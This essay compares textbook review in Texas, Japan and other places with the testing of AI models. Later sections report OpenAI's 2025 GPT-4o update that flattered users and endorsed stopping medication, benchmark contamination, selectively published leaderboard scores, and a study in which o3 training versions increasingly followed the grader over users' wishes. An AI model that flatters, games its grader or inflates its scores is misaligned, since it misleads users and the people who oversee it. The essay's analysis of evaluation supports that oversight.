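Supporters of the order could point to an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, which is a factual error by anyone's standard. But the order also gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its main example of an ideological dogma. A company that wants to pass therefore has to consider which ideas the current administration regards as dogma, and a later president could substitute other ideas while keeping the word "neutrality".

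Whether the order affects other users depends on how developers comply. A textbook publisher has to pay for a separate Texas edition, but an AI company can give its model different instructions for government users at little cost, so the effect could stay within the government. If the company instead changes how it trains the model, the change will reach all its customers.

### Overriding the verdict

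Mel Gabler, an oil company clerk, and his wife Norma influenced Texas textbooks for four decades without holding office. In 1961 they began checking their sons' schoolbooks and found that Texas had a little-known procedure for citizens to comment on them. They founded Educational Research Analysts, a conservative Christian group that read textbooks line by line and sent its objections to publishers and officials.

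The Gablers' diligence gave them much of their power. In 1992 Texas fined publishers almost $1 million for hundreds of errors the couple had found in 10 history books the state had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Norma Gabler, 84; influenced school textbooks across the nation*. One book said President Truman ended the Korean War with an atomic bomb. People who find mistakes like that earn a hearing for their other complaints. The Gablers had many, including that books should call the American invasion of Grenada a "rescue".

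Texas officials came to treat Mel and Norma Gabler almost as part of the review system. One board member directed representatives of the publisher McGraw-Hill to the Gablers and two other religious advocacy groups (The Texas Observer, *McGraw-Hill Sees the Light*). In 1999 the board passed a resolution honouring the Gablers' "sacrificial service" in textbook review (National Center for Science Education, *Texas Board of Education Honors Mel and Norma Gabler*, 1999).

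Their successor, Neal Frey, had his greatest win in 2004. The day before the board voted on a set of health textbooks, Terri Leo, a Republican member, gave the publishers a list of more than 200 changes. Most came from Frey, according to *Reading From the Right* (Cavanagh, 2005). The publishers and board members rejected most of them but agreed to define marriage more clearly as the union of a man and a woman. Frey did not testify or attend the hearings. His organisation had a budget of about $120,000 a year.

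Publishers had one day to decide whether to resist a board member who was about to vote on their books. A request under those conditions can work almost as well as an order. Two years earlier, a history book had dropped out of the Texas adoption before the board voted. It mentioned prostitution in frontier towns, which a board member thought unsuitable for high school pupils, according to The New York Times' *Books often give history a facelift* (2002).

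In Japan, public protest reversed part of a political decision. In March 2007 the education ministry told publishers to delete descriptions of the army's role in ordering mass suicides by civilians during the Battle of Okinawa, as The Japan Times reported. People in Okinawa, where families still remembered the deaths, protested in large numbers. In December the ministry let publishers restore references to the army's involvement, but not a plain statement that the army had ordered people to kill themselves.

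The protesters succeeded where Ienaga's lawsuit over his own account of civilian deaths in the same battle had failed. They could do so only because the ministry had already published its demands and because a whole prefecture cared about the passage, as it would not have about a paragraph on tax policy.

CAISSI issues no formal verdicts, so the closest a politician could come to overturning one is to keep the centre's findings from the public. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, and the reason is still unclear because the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Staff may have too little time, companies may have objected, or officials may have disliked the results. Because readers cannot rule out interference, the centre's future findings will be less persuasive even if nobody has interfered.

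### The case for political control

Some political influence on reviewers is legitimate, because taxpayers fund public schools and what their children should learn about their country is partly a question of values. Historians can establish that slavery caused the Civil War, but they have no special authority over how many hours an eleven-year-old should spend on Texas versus China.

David Bradley, a Republican on the Texas board, made this case in 2010. He told Robelen that the board had listened to experts and then exercised its "proper role and responsibility" by settling the final text. He also pointed out that the drafters had made contentious choices themselves. They had removed Christmas from a list of religious holidays but kept Easter.

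Frey also defended state control on practical grounds, arguing that if Texas left the choice to its districts, people would fight the same battle more than a thousand times. The historian Diane Ravitch concluded instead that abolishing state adoption would reduce the influence of pressure groups. Ravitch is probably right about national campaigns, which gain much more from winning over a state board than a single district. But a small district has fewer experts to help it resist a determined local group.

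The 2026 election partly supports the democratic argument. The board's changes angered many Texans, and voters replaced its majority within months. But Republicans had controlled the board since the 1994 election, and several generations of pupils went through school in that time. Voters also choose board members for many reasons, and few are likely to have read the standards.

Kel Seliger, a Republican state senator, raised a different objection in 2010, complaining that the board's elected "lawyers and dentists" were going through the curriculum line by line. Elected members can legitimately decide that pupils should study more Texas history without rewriting the curriculum's sentences themselves. The new Democratic majority will have the same power, and one of its members has already expressed interest in revisiting the science standards, which the board is not due to review before 2033.

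Bringing CAISSI closer to the White House could also have benefits. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it could use. Test results may also have more effect if they quickly reach officials who can act on them.

The argument for giving CAISI access to the White House is stronger than the argument for putting it under White House supervision. Britain's better-funded institute also belongs to a government department. CAISI could brief the president's staff every week and still publish its own conclusions. It would be a warning sign if CAISI gained money and influence but still said nothing about particular models.

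### Technical and contested standards

Technical standards may attract less interference than contested ones, and the Texas record gives this some support. In November 2026, a committee that had studied mathematics teaching for nearly two years recommended targeted revisions to the standards rather than a complete rewrite. Teach the Vote reported that the board approved a timetable ending in 2028. By contrast, members argued about social studies until two in the morning.

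Florida's rejection of 54 of 132 mathematics textbooks in 2022 shows that politics can affect the review of even a technical subject. The dispute was partly about critical race theory, an academic approach to racism in law and institutions. Officials were enforcing rules about non-mathematical content that might appear in the books, such as the subject of a word problem. They later accepted some of the books after the publishers revised them.

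Evolution is an even clearer exception, because biologists have long regarded the main question as settled. But according to the National Center for Science Education, conservative majorities in Texas have repeatedly weakened how standards and textbooks treat it. Interference seems to depend more on whether an organised group dislikes the experts' answer than on whether the experts agree.

Technical language can also disguise a contested decision. Japan's reviewers changed the passage on Ainu land under a rule against wording that pupils might misunderstand. In the same round, they changed one publisher's account of Takeshima, an island that South Korea also claims, to say that Japan is considered to have secured possession of it in the 17th century. Another publisher had written much the same thing, but the reviewers made it say only that people knew of the island's existence, even though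 a rule about accuracy should produce the same result for both.

In 2018, Texas teachers tried to turn a contested choice into a technical one by using a rubric to decide which historical figures to cut from the history standards. Figures earned points for influence and for representing a diverse perspective. Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author and campaigner, scored 7 out of 20, and removing her would have saved 40 minutes of teaching. Disability rights activists objected, and the board kept her. The rubric showed the teachers' reasoning, but it couldn't resolve disagreements about what deserved points.

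One advantage of a technical standard is that outsiders can show when someone has misapplied it. The Gablers could prove that Truman never dropped an atomic bomb on Korea, and nobody's politics affected the answer. Nobody can prove in the same way that a textbook is patriotic enough or that a chatbot is neutral. China accepts this openly in its tests for "core socialist values", since officials there are meant to enforce a political line.

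By this reasoning, a test of whether a model can break into a computer system should be fairly resistant to politics, because few voters have strong feelings about the right score. But AI companies have a lot of money at stake in the result, and governments want their own companies to stay ahead. The choice of threshold is also contested, because it depends on how much risk people should accept in return for a useful model. Since the NSA's threshold is secret, officials could also move it to spare a favoured company without outsiders noticing.

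## Why do reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers can also pass a faulty product without pressure from politicians. A large recent example is Bluebonnet Learning, a set of reading and mathematics courses published by the Texas Education Agency, which also runs the state's textbook review. The State Board of Education narrowly approved Bluebonnet in November 2024, and schools began using it the following year. In January 2026 the agency asked the board for permission to make about 4,200 corrections.

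### Bluebonnet's 4,200 corrections

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the requests included 547 replacements for images with licensing problems and fixes to typos, formatting and page numbers. Teachers had also complained about wrong answer keys and missing pages. One administrator wrote that the teacher's materials listed a story that wasn't there (Edison, 2026, *Errors in Texas-developed learning materials will cost millions*).

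The board put off its decision because members wanted time to read the list, which one of them had first seen the day before. On February 25 it approved the changes by 9 votes to 6. *SBOE special-called meeting highlights philosophical divides* (Sheffield, 2026) reports that the six opponents thought so many corrections pointed to weaknesses in the original review. By then about a quarter of Texas districts had said they were using at least part of the reading course, which covered about 400,000 pupils.

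The figure of 4,200 overstates the number of mistakes. Jake Kobersky, an agency spokesman, told The Texas Tribune that some changes were improvements teachers had suggested, and that the board has to approve every edit separately. The agency told the Associated Press there were about 1,900 changes, and mentioned duplicate corrections in teacher guides, workbooks and other documents. The Associated Press's *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas' Bible-infused curriculum* (2026) doesn't make clear whether the 1,900 includes those duplicates.

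Another agency official called the factual errors "minimal" but gave no number. Whether they were minimal depends on what counts as a factual error. The Texas Education Agency's 2023 plan for the review, *IMRA Process*, defined a factual error as information that "can indisputably be disproven" and included a reference to the wrong page among its examples. By that definition, the wrong page numbers in Bluebonnet were factual errors too.

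Four other publishers that asked for corrections at about the same time had 16 edits between them, compared with 4,200 for Bluebonnet. Bluebonnet is a much bigger product, with more than 2,100 components, and averaged about two edits per component. A publisher's count also depends on how hard it looks for mistakes and how many teachers use the product and complain. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

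Printing and shipping corrected books and disposing of the old ones will cost taxpayers up to $8.4 million, or at most about $2,000 per change. The agency says it has fired the vendor responsible and changed its contracts so that vendors pay for future errors. Texas has fined private publishers up to $200,000 for errors, the board's vice chair said in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas education board approves more than 4,000 corrections to Bible-infused Bluebonnet curriculum* (2026). The board's rules set no penalty for errors in the state's own materials, and a fine would only move public money from one account to another.

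People kept finding mistakes after the vote. On the first day of term in August 2026, a school board member in Colorado looked through some of the reading course her district had just adopted and found a map that put Houston next to the Florida panhandle (Ayala, 2026, *Colorado district mirroring Houston ISD reforms backtracks on Bluebonnet*). The district dropped the course on the third day of school, partly because of the errors and partly because so many of the lessons were about Texas.

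### Too much to read

In 1964 the physicist Richard Feynman joined the California commission that evaluated mathematics textbooks. He described this in a 1985 memoir, which The Textbook Letter's *Annals of Corruption* (1999) presented as a case study. The state's book depository sent him about 300 pounds of books to read while he worked as a professor. One publisher had missed the deadline for a book in a three-book series, so it sent a volume with blank pages between the covers.

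Six of the commission's ten members still reported ratings for the blank book, and the average was as good as when eight or nine members had rated a book. In the passage quoted in *Corruption in textbook-adoption proceedings* (Daisey, 2008), Feynman says that the others had worked hard at handing out books and collecting reports from other people. He was the only member who had read all the books.

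Feynman compared the ratings to trying to find the length of the Emperor of China's nose by averaging the guesses of people who had never seen him. Adding more guesses makes the average steadier but no closer to the truth. Feynman told the story two decades later and enjoyed telling it, so he may have embellished the details. But a commission that looks only at average scores can't tell whether its members have read the book.

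The 2023 Texas plan assigned a team of five to review each product for a span of grades, such as kindergarten to second grade. The team had to check the product's coverage of state standards, teaching quality, suitability and facts. After the Bluebonnet errors, the agency increased the team to eight. The three extra reviewers will catch more mistakes if they read pages that the others skimmed, but will add much less if all eight go through the same scoring sheet together.

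Late changes give reviewers more to read. The Texas Education Agency's *IMRA Review Cycle 2024 Report Summary* (2024) for Bluebonnet's fourth-grade reading course is dated eight days before board members met to consider it. It lists 38 changes that the agency, as publisher, had made to that grade alone. One affected 12 lessons across more than 300 pages of a teacher guide on the Middle Ages, and the description of the new text was little more than "Text edited". To find out whether the edits had introduced mistakes, a reviewer would have had to compare the two versions line by line.

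The board then faced the same problem with the corrections. Some members thought there were too many to vet properly, according to TexEdNews' *Feb. 25 State Board of Education Special Meeting Highlights*. The worry is reasonable because other Texas publishers have introduced new errors while making required corrections.

Public comment helps, but people read what interests them. Bluebonnet's third-grade reading course, part of a series already notorious for its Bible stories, drew 374 public comments in 2024, while the eighth-grade mathematics course drew none. The official reviewers also recorded no errors or feedback for the mathematics course, according to the Texas Education Agency (2024). A wrong answer in a mathematics key is likely to remain until a teacher uses it to mark a pupil's correct answer wrong.

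Reviewers who work unpaid or in their spare time have little reason to read page 300 as carefully as page 3. The state didn't pay Mel and Norma Gabler either, but they found hundreds of errors that its review had missed. They had chosen the work and could spend as many evenings on it as they liked. Pay probably matters mostly because it gets people who are less obsessed to put in the hours.

Even full-time experts miss errors when there is too much to check. In 2022 the Japanese publisher Tokyo Shoseki had to make about 1,200 corrections to a high school atlas that the education ministry had already authorized. An atlas contains thousands of place names, symbols and index entries, and expertise in geography is little help in checking whether each index entry gives the right map square. The ministry's published defect counts therefore include only the errors its specialists noticed.

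### Looking for something else

Reviewers tend to find what their scoring sheet covers. Bluebonnet's kindergarten reading course scored 488 out of 488 for quality, and its reviewers listed no weaknesses, according to the Texas Education Agency's *IMRA Review Cycle 2024 Report* (2024). The other grades scored about as well. Members of the public alleged far more factual errors than the reviewers did, though most of the public's allegations concerned one grade.

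| Bluebonnet reading course, 2024 | Quality score | Factual errors alleged by reviewers | Factual errors alleged by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 488 / 488 | 1 | 27 |
| Grade 1 | 511 / 511 | 1 | 3 |
| Grade 2 | 536 / 536 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade 3 | 513 / 513 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade 4 | 378 / 382 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade 5 | 378 / 382 | 0 | 4 |

The reviewers alleged only two errors in six years' worth of reading lessons, which is very few for a product that later needed so much correction. That figure can't be compared directly with the 4,200 later corrections, because those also covered mathematics and many were duplicates, improvements or licensing problems. Some of the public's 34 allegations may also have been mistaken.

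The reviewers' seven comments on the fourth-grade course suggest that their attention went to the teaching instructions. All seven asked for small additions, often to match the state's standards more closely. One reviewer wanted the teacher guide to tell pupils when to use "certain volume levels" in a presentation. Another wanted the phrase "follows directions" added to a sentence that already implied it. The agency accepted three of the suggestions and rejected four.

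These comments are sensible for a reviewer whose main task is to find evidence that a course covers each standard. The publisher supplies the page references, so she starts with the pages it most wants her to see. She can finish the task without noticing a wrong page number in another workbook or a photograph that nobody has the right to print.

There is only weak evidence that the agency's conflict of interest explains the high scores. Courses from several private publishers also got full marks in the same cycle (Texas Education Agency, *IMRA Cycle 2024 Materials Under Consideration and Commissioner Recommendations*, 2024). The scoring sheet rewarded features such as pacing guides and cumulative phonics practice, which a course can have even if it is full of typos.

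The conflict did more visible damage afterward. Some board members wanted to ask the people who had worked on Bluebonnet about the errors. The official who helps run the review advised against it because the agency preferred that board members deal with its review staff. The chair said he couldn't force anyone to testify, so board members approved the corrections without a public explanation from the people who had made the mistakes.

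### Trusting the producer

In 2010 a history professor in Williamsburg, Virginia, read in her son's fourth-grade history book that thousands of African Americans had fought for the South in the Civil War, many of them under Stonewall Jackson. She knew that most historians reject this. The state's review committee had called the book "accurate and unbiased", according to *A Better Approach to Textbook Adoptions* (Hakim, 2010). The book's author said she had done her research on the internet, where her source was the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a heritage group.

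Virginia then had historians read the publisher's books, and they found dozens of errors. One passage had the United States entering the First World War in 1916, a year early. Another gave the Confederacy 12 states instead of 11. Anyone with an encyclopedia could have caught those two. The claim about black soldiers is harder to catch, because a teacher without training in the period has no particular reason to look it up.

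A reviewer can't look everything up, so she has to decide which statements to doubt. Hakim, who writes history books for children, wanted historians to comment on history books and scientists on science books. Experts help mainly because they know which sentences are suspicious. But they cost more than teachers, and a professor of Civil War history may be no better than anyone else at spotting a mistake about ancient Egypt.

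Reviewers who lack that knowledge rely on the producer. Before reading the books, Feynman's colleagues went to sessions where publishers explained them. Texas publishers sign affidavits that they have checked their materials for errors. This is a reasonable requirement, since the publisher is in the best position to check. But the publisher may expect the state to catch whatever it missed, while the state assumes the publisher has already looked, and then neither checks properly. The Texas State Board of Education must by law determine that materials are free from factual error, but in practice it relies on other people to read them.

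### How to estimate the errors nobody found

A board can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. Suppose two people check a book separately. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 58 distinct errors (40 + 30 − 12).

The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or 30%. If she is equally good at finding the rest, then her 30 errors are also about 30% of the total, so the book contains about 100:

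40 × 30 / 12 = 100

About 42 errors therefore remain unfound. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, put them back, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 8 shared errors instead of 12, it would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75. The method also assumes that every error is about equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Both reviewers will tend to catch typos on the first page, but two reviewers with the same training may both miss false claims about Confederate soldiers.

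If both reviewers overlook the same hard errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose the book has 50 more errors that only a historian would recognise. Two teachers could produce the same lists as before, and the formula would still give 100, but the true total would be 150, with 92 unfound. The estimate covers only the kinds of error the reviewers can see, so it works better when they have different backgrounds.

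The formula can also greatly overestimate the number of missed errors if one reviewer concentrates on the first half of the book and the other on the second, because their lists will hardly overlap.

The method estimates how many errors remain from the overlap between reviewers' lists, so each reviewer needs to make a list before talking to the others. Texas review teams meet weekly to reach consensus on their findings. If they combine the errors they found before anyone has written them down, the board gets a single list that doesn't show which errors were found by more than one reviewer. The Bluebonnet reports also lack this information. They give the number of errors that reviewers and the public alleged in the kindergarten course, but not the number that both groups alleged, so nobody can estimate how many were left.

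### When the product has no last page

This method doesn't work for an AI model, which has no fixed number of errors because it keeps producing new answers. Testers can only sample its behaviour and estimate how often it fails.

Suppose that testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials cleanly, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. A model that fails more often has an even smaller chance. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. The shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials:

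3 / 3,000 = 1 / 1,000

If testing shows only that a model fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses, the model could still fail 100,000 times in 100 million uses. The true number may be much lower, or even zero. To show with the same confidence that the model would fail no more than about once in 100 million uses, the testers would need 300 million clean trials.

Even the weaker result assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble what users will ask. Testers may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 questions than from 30 trials, in which case the bound is closer to 1 in 10. A clean record on chemistry questions is also very weak evidence of how the model will talk to a lonely user.

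The calculation also assumes that testers recognise a failure when they see one. The Texas reviewers weren't looking for unlicensed photographs, so a much larger sample of pages would not have helped them find them.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI made this kind of mistake on April 25, 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable. Users posted conversations in which it praised terrible business ideas and supported a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI wrote a week later that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

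OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's abilities, such as mathematics and coding, checked it for dangerous behaviour and asked experienced staff to talk to it. It had also given the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The automated results looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Part of the cause was in the training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, so this reward favoured agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought it had weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The trial with users had much the same weakness, because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

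None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured flattery, although it had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the good test results and the positive reactions from users, and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI's reviewers did better than the Texas reviewers in one respect, because a few of them noticed that something was wrong. But they had no score to attach to it, and people in a launch meeting can easily discount a vague complaint when all the metrics are good.

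Afterward OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process and treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release. Even without a precise measurement, it would block a release if people who had used the model had a bad enough impression of it. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions before launch, and announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

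The new test for flattery should catch another update like this one, but not a fault that nobody has thought to measure. The permission to stop a launch on a tester's judgement is therefore probably the more important change. Each use of it will delay a launch, and some of those delays will prove unnecessary.

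## How do publishers and AI developers work to the test?

Textbook publishers have often known what reviewers would look for and written their books to include it. OpenAI, by contrast, was not trying to get around its own tests when it made GPT-4o more flattering.

Most accounts of how publishers worked to the test come from critics of state adoption. According to *Textbook Rules Have Backfired, Report Contends* (Rothman, 1988), Harriet Tyson-Bernstein's *A Conspiracy of Good Intentions* (1988), written for a nonprofit that promoted the liberal arts, blamed state officials more than publishers for bad textbooks. The Fordham Institute made a similar case in 2004 and borrowed many of her examples, so the two reports are not independent evidence. Fordham also planned to press lawmakers in the main adoption states to abolish state adoption, which gave it a reason to pick the worst cases. Tyson-Bernstein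 did not recommend abolition, because she thought it unrealistic and feared it would create new problems. Districts in the 28 states without state lists had copied the adoption states' review methods, so abolishing the lists would not have ended those methods.

### Writing for the checklist

Most of the big adoption states required publishers to submit correlation charts, which matched a book to the state's standards page by page and sometimes paragraph by paragraph. According to Tyson-Bernstein, publishers knew that hardly anyone read the charts. Some states also paid contractors to search the text for keywords by computer. In such a search, a book that used the word "mitosis" four times in two pages would score higher than one that explained mitosis well in a page and a half but used the word only twice. Publishers put the key terms in bold, repeated them and renamed old exercises "Critical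 Thinking".

In Edutopia's *A Textbook Example of What's Wrong with Education* (2004), former textbook editor Tamim Ansary described how his company developed a completely new language course. Its editors listed every topic and skill in all the textbooks then in use and merged the lists. They then spent hundreds of hours deciding whether the text could "arguably be said to support each objective" in the important states' standards. Years later, a freelance editor sent him the corresponding lessons from three rival publishers, all of which he had written, and asked him to cover the same things, only better. A state comparing four books made this way has less choice than it seems to.

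Long lists of required topics also led to what Dolores Durkin of the University of Illinois called "mentioning". A pupil might read that Aristotle studied 150 city-states and put his conclusions in a book, but never learn what he concluded. That sentence is enough to meet a requirement to cover Aristotle. Because no two states had the same list, publishers selling nationally had to mention everything that any important state required. An official of the publishers' association told the Fordham Institute that "no one punishes a publisher for having too much material". The six leading American history textbooks that Fordham's historians reviewed in 2004 averaged 1,000 pages.

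Publishers could respond to a rejection in the same way. California refused many science textbooks in 1985, largely because they avoided evolution and other contentious subjects. In *On Teaching and Textbook Publishing*, Woodward (1987) complained that publishers added only a paragraph or two to the rejected books. His article is an opinion piece, but the response he describes makes commercial sense, because adding a paragraph was the cheapest way to provide some of the coverage of evolution that the state had asked for.

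### Short sentences and attractive pages

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences. States used these formulas to match books to pupils' abilities, and some refused any book with the wrong score. One common formula, Flesch–Kincaid, estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

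The sentence "The river flooded because the farmers had cut down the trees" has 11 words and 15 syllables, and it scores 4.8. An editor who needs a lower score could write "The farmers cut down the trees. The river flooded," which scores 1.9. The score has dropped by almost three grades, but without the word "because," a child has to guess that one event caused the other.

Tyson-Bernstein thought such editing had reduced textbooks to "a thin stream of staccato prose". She also described editors who replaced long words with short ones, such as "elephant" with "it". Education Week (1982) had already reported a recommendation to warn adoption committees against choosing books by readability formula alone. In 2004 the Fordham Institute was still asking states to stop using the formulas, though it accepted that they could help as a rough guide.

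A study in the early 1980s found that reviewers had about 70 criteria to apply to each book, and many resorted to flicking through it. They noticed the cover, the colour pictures and the extra teaching aids, so publishers spent money on those. Some publishers chose the pictures before anyone had written the text. Texas's rating sheets also long gave credit for extra materials, which rewarded publishers for quantity.

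A distinguished name on a book can also impress a hurried reviewer. Theodore Rabb, a Princeton historian, agreed to assess a textbook for Fordham and then found himself listed on the book's editorial advisory board, though he had never seen the book. Ansary once heard his boss complain that a set of books was finished but still had no author.

### Claims of alignment

After most states adopted the Common Core, many publishers advertised their books as aligned with the new standards. *Research Questions Common-Core Claims by Publishers* (Herold and Molnar, 2014) describes an analysis of about 700 textbooks from 35 series by a team led by William Schmidt of Michigan State University. Schmidt found that some of the supposedly aligned books were virtually identical to their old versions.

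Morgan Polikoff of the University of Southern California measured the match in more detail in *How well aligned are textbooks to the Common Core Standards in mathematics?* (2015). He compared seven fourth-grade mathematics books used in Florida with the Common Core standards, looking at the topics each book covered and the kind of thinking it required of pupils. Three of the books claimed to be aligned, three were earlier versions of those books, and the seventh made no specific claim. The figures here come from his draft, which THE Journal summarised in *Florida Textbooks not Aligned to Common Core* (2014).

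His strictest measure required a book to give each kind of content the same share of space as the standards did. Between 27% and 38% of the books' content passed. When he ignored the proportions, 63% to 79% matched. He then measured how much of each book's content was in the standards at all. The range was similar, 70% to 76%, but the books ranked in nearly the opposite order. A publisher could therefore honestly claim that its book was well aligned by choosing the measure that suited it.

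The books differed most from the standards in what they asked pupils to do:

| Kind of work | Share of the standards | Share of the textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising and following procedures | 60% | 88–93% |
| Showing understanding | Almost a third | 7–12% |
| The two most demanding levels | 11% | Almost none |

Polikoff found that the aligned books were 60% to 70% identical to their earlier versions. We would expect this if publishers worked from a list of topics, because adding a heading on fractions costs much less than writing new exercises that make pupils explain their reasoning. Some overlap is harmless, since fractions had not changed, but the old exercises most needed replacing.

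Publishers objected to Polikoff's findings. McGraw-Hill said that some of them came from supplements to a programme it no longer marketed. The head of the publishers' schools group pointed out that California had just approved 30 Common Core mathematics programmes after an "exhaustive" review. Seven books from one state are also a small sample. But EdReports judged in its first reviews that 17 of 20 mathematics series did not live up to their claims, according to Education Week (2015). Its sample included books that had passed state review. A later study of eighth-grade books in California, *The Equitable Distribution of Opportunity to Learn in Mathematics Textbooks*, also found poor alignment. California's approval may not have been as reassuring as the publishers suggested.

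### Payments to Japanese teachers

Japanese publishers have less reason to game the education ministry's review because almost every book passes. They compete instead for adoption by local boards, and many have tried to win over the teachers who advise those boards.

In August 2014 the publisher Sanseido invited 11 junior high school principals to a Tokyo hotel. It showed them an English textbook that the ministry was still screening, although the rules barred outsiders from seeing it, and paid each ¥50,000 plus expenses. Sanseido did not urge them to choose the book, but five of the 11 later took part in adoption decisions, according to The Japan Times (2015).

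When the meeting came to light, the ministry told the other publishers to investigate themselves. In January 2016 it announced that 12 of the 22 publishers had shown books under review to more than 5,000 teachers and local officials. Most of the 12 had also offered money, to a total of nearly 4,000 teachers, The Japan Times (2016) reported. The true figures may be higher, since the publishers did the counting. Publishers had done both before. Tokyo Shoseki had paid about 30 English teachers ¥10,000 each at a hotel in Nagoya in 2010, according to The Japan Times (2016). The Japan Times (2005) reported that Fuso had sent drafts to teachers and boards more than eight months before the ministry approved its books in 2005.

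It is unclear whether the payments affected which books were adopted. Kawasaki City told MEXT that 72 local people had seen books and taken payments. Thirteen of them were in a position to influence adoption, but the city found no effect on its choices. In Nara Prefecture, publishers named 85 local teachers, 33 of whom had helped assess books for adoption. MEXT found two cases there of schools switching to a new publisher. But schools also switch for ordinary reasons, and counting switches would miss payments that helped a publisher keep existing business.

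The penalties were mild at first, and Sanseido received a written warning. MEXT later told boards not to appoint reviewers who had advised a publisher or helped edit its books. MEXT's authorization rules also cover publishers that have acted unfairly over a book in the same subject, so misconduct can affect a publisher's next review.

In June 2016 another publisher, Taishukan, admitted giving about 1,500 sets of free materials to schools that had chosen its English textbooks, according to The Japan Times (2016). Its president headed the industry association that banned such gifts. A month later MEXT ordered two publishers to report on their dealings with teachers, because competition officials had found them sending seasonal gifts (MLex's *Japanese education ministry orders publishers to file reports on deals with teachers* (2016)). The industry wrote a code of conduct, but the ministry confirmed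 that a publisher had bought meals for people involved in adoption in 2022.

Some of the teachers probably gave useful advice. But publishers already have schoolteachers on the committees that write their books, and could have asked for more opinions before applying for authorization.

### The cheapest way to pass

Publishers might neglect quality even if they have nothing against it, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a book needs 12 points to pass. Each unit of money spent on quality, such as clearer explanations, earns 1 point, while each unit spent on appearance, such as photographs and bold keywords, earns 2 because reviewers notice it more easily. The cheapest way to pass is then to spend 6 units on appearance and none on quality.

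| Review | Points per unit of appearance | Cheapest pass | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 12 | 2 | 6 units of appearance | 6 |
| Pass mark of 24 | 2 | 12 units of appearance | 12 |
| Pass mark of 12, closer checking | 0.5 | 12 units of quality | 12 |

Doubling the pass mark doubles the publisher's costs without helping pupils. Closer checking that cuts the reward for appearance from 2 points to half a point costs the publisher just as much, but it makes quality the cheaper way to pass. The cut has to be large enough, because if the reward fell only to 1.2 points, the publisher would buy 10 units of appearance and no quality.

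The model includes only the incentive that the review creates, so real publishers don't behave quite as it predicts. They also have to sell books to teachers, who may notice that the explanations are bad, and some publishers take pride in their work.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the general theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If someone has several tasks and only some are easy to measure, a strong reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity. They concluded that a weaker reward, or even a fixed wage, can work better when important tasks are hard to measure. By that reasoning, Texas's bonus of $40 per pupil makes gaming the rubric more tempting, because so much money depends on it. But if nothing depended on the rubric,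 publishers could ignore it.

### Familiar questions and selected scores

AI developers face the same choice between improving a model and improving its score, but they can also raise the score by accident. They train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. That text may include published test problems and their answers, which researchers call contamination, and the model may then recall an answer without being able to work it out.

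SWE-bench Verified, once a leading test of AI coding, measures how well AI models fix real bugs in public software projects, where the original programmers' fixes are also public. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI also found that many of the automated tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

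Problems with unstated requirements make memorisation easier to spot. Suppose 10 of 100 problems accept only a fix that matches a detail missing from the question. A highly skilled model that had never seen the answers would score about 90, so a model that scores 98 has probably memorised some of them.

A developer can also choose which scores the public sees. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

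Testing many versions can raise the best score through luck alone. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Trying several versions and keeping the best is a sensible way to develop a product, but the winner needs a fresh test because its winning score is probably too high.

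### Learning to please the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, often another program, scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer wants the model to become more useful, but the model could instead learn to produce whatever scores well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often, which shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency. The run included no safety training, so the study does not show how often a released model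 would do the same.

Ansary and his fellow editors were about to choose an Isaac Asimov story for a reading anthology when someone remembered that Asimov had drawn a protest at a Texas adoption over a rumoured link to a Communist front. Someone else suggested another story, and the group chose it without further discussion. Ansary realised only later that they had censored Asimov's story. The editors had learned from earlier hearings what caused trouble, and they avoided it without deciding to.

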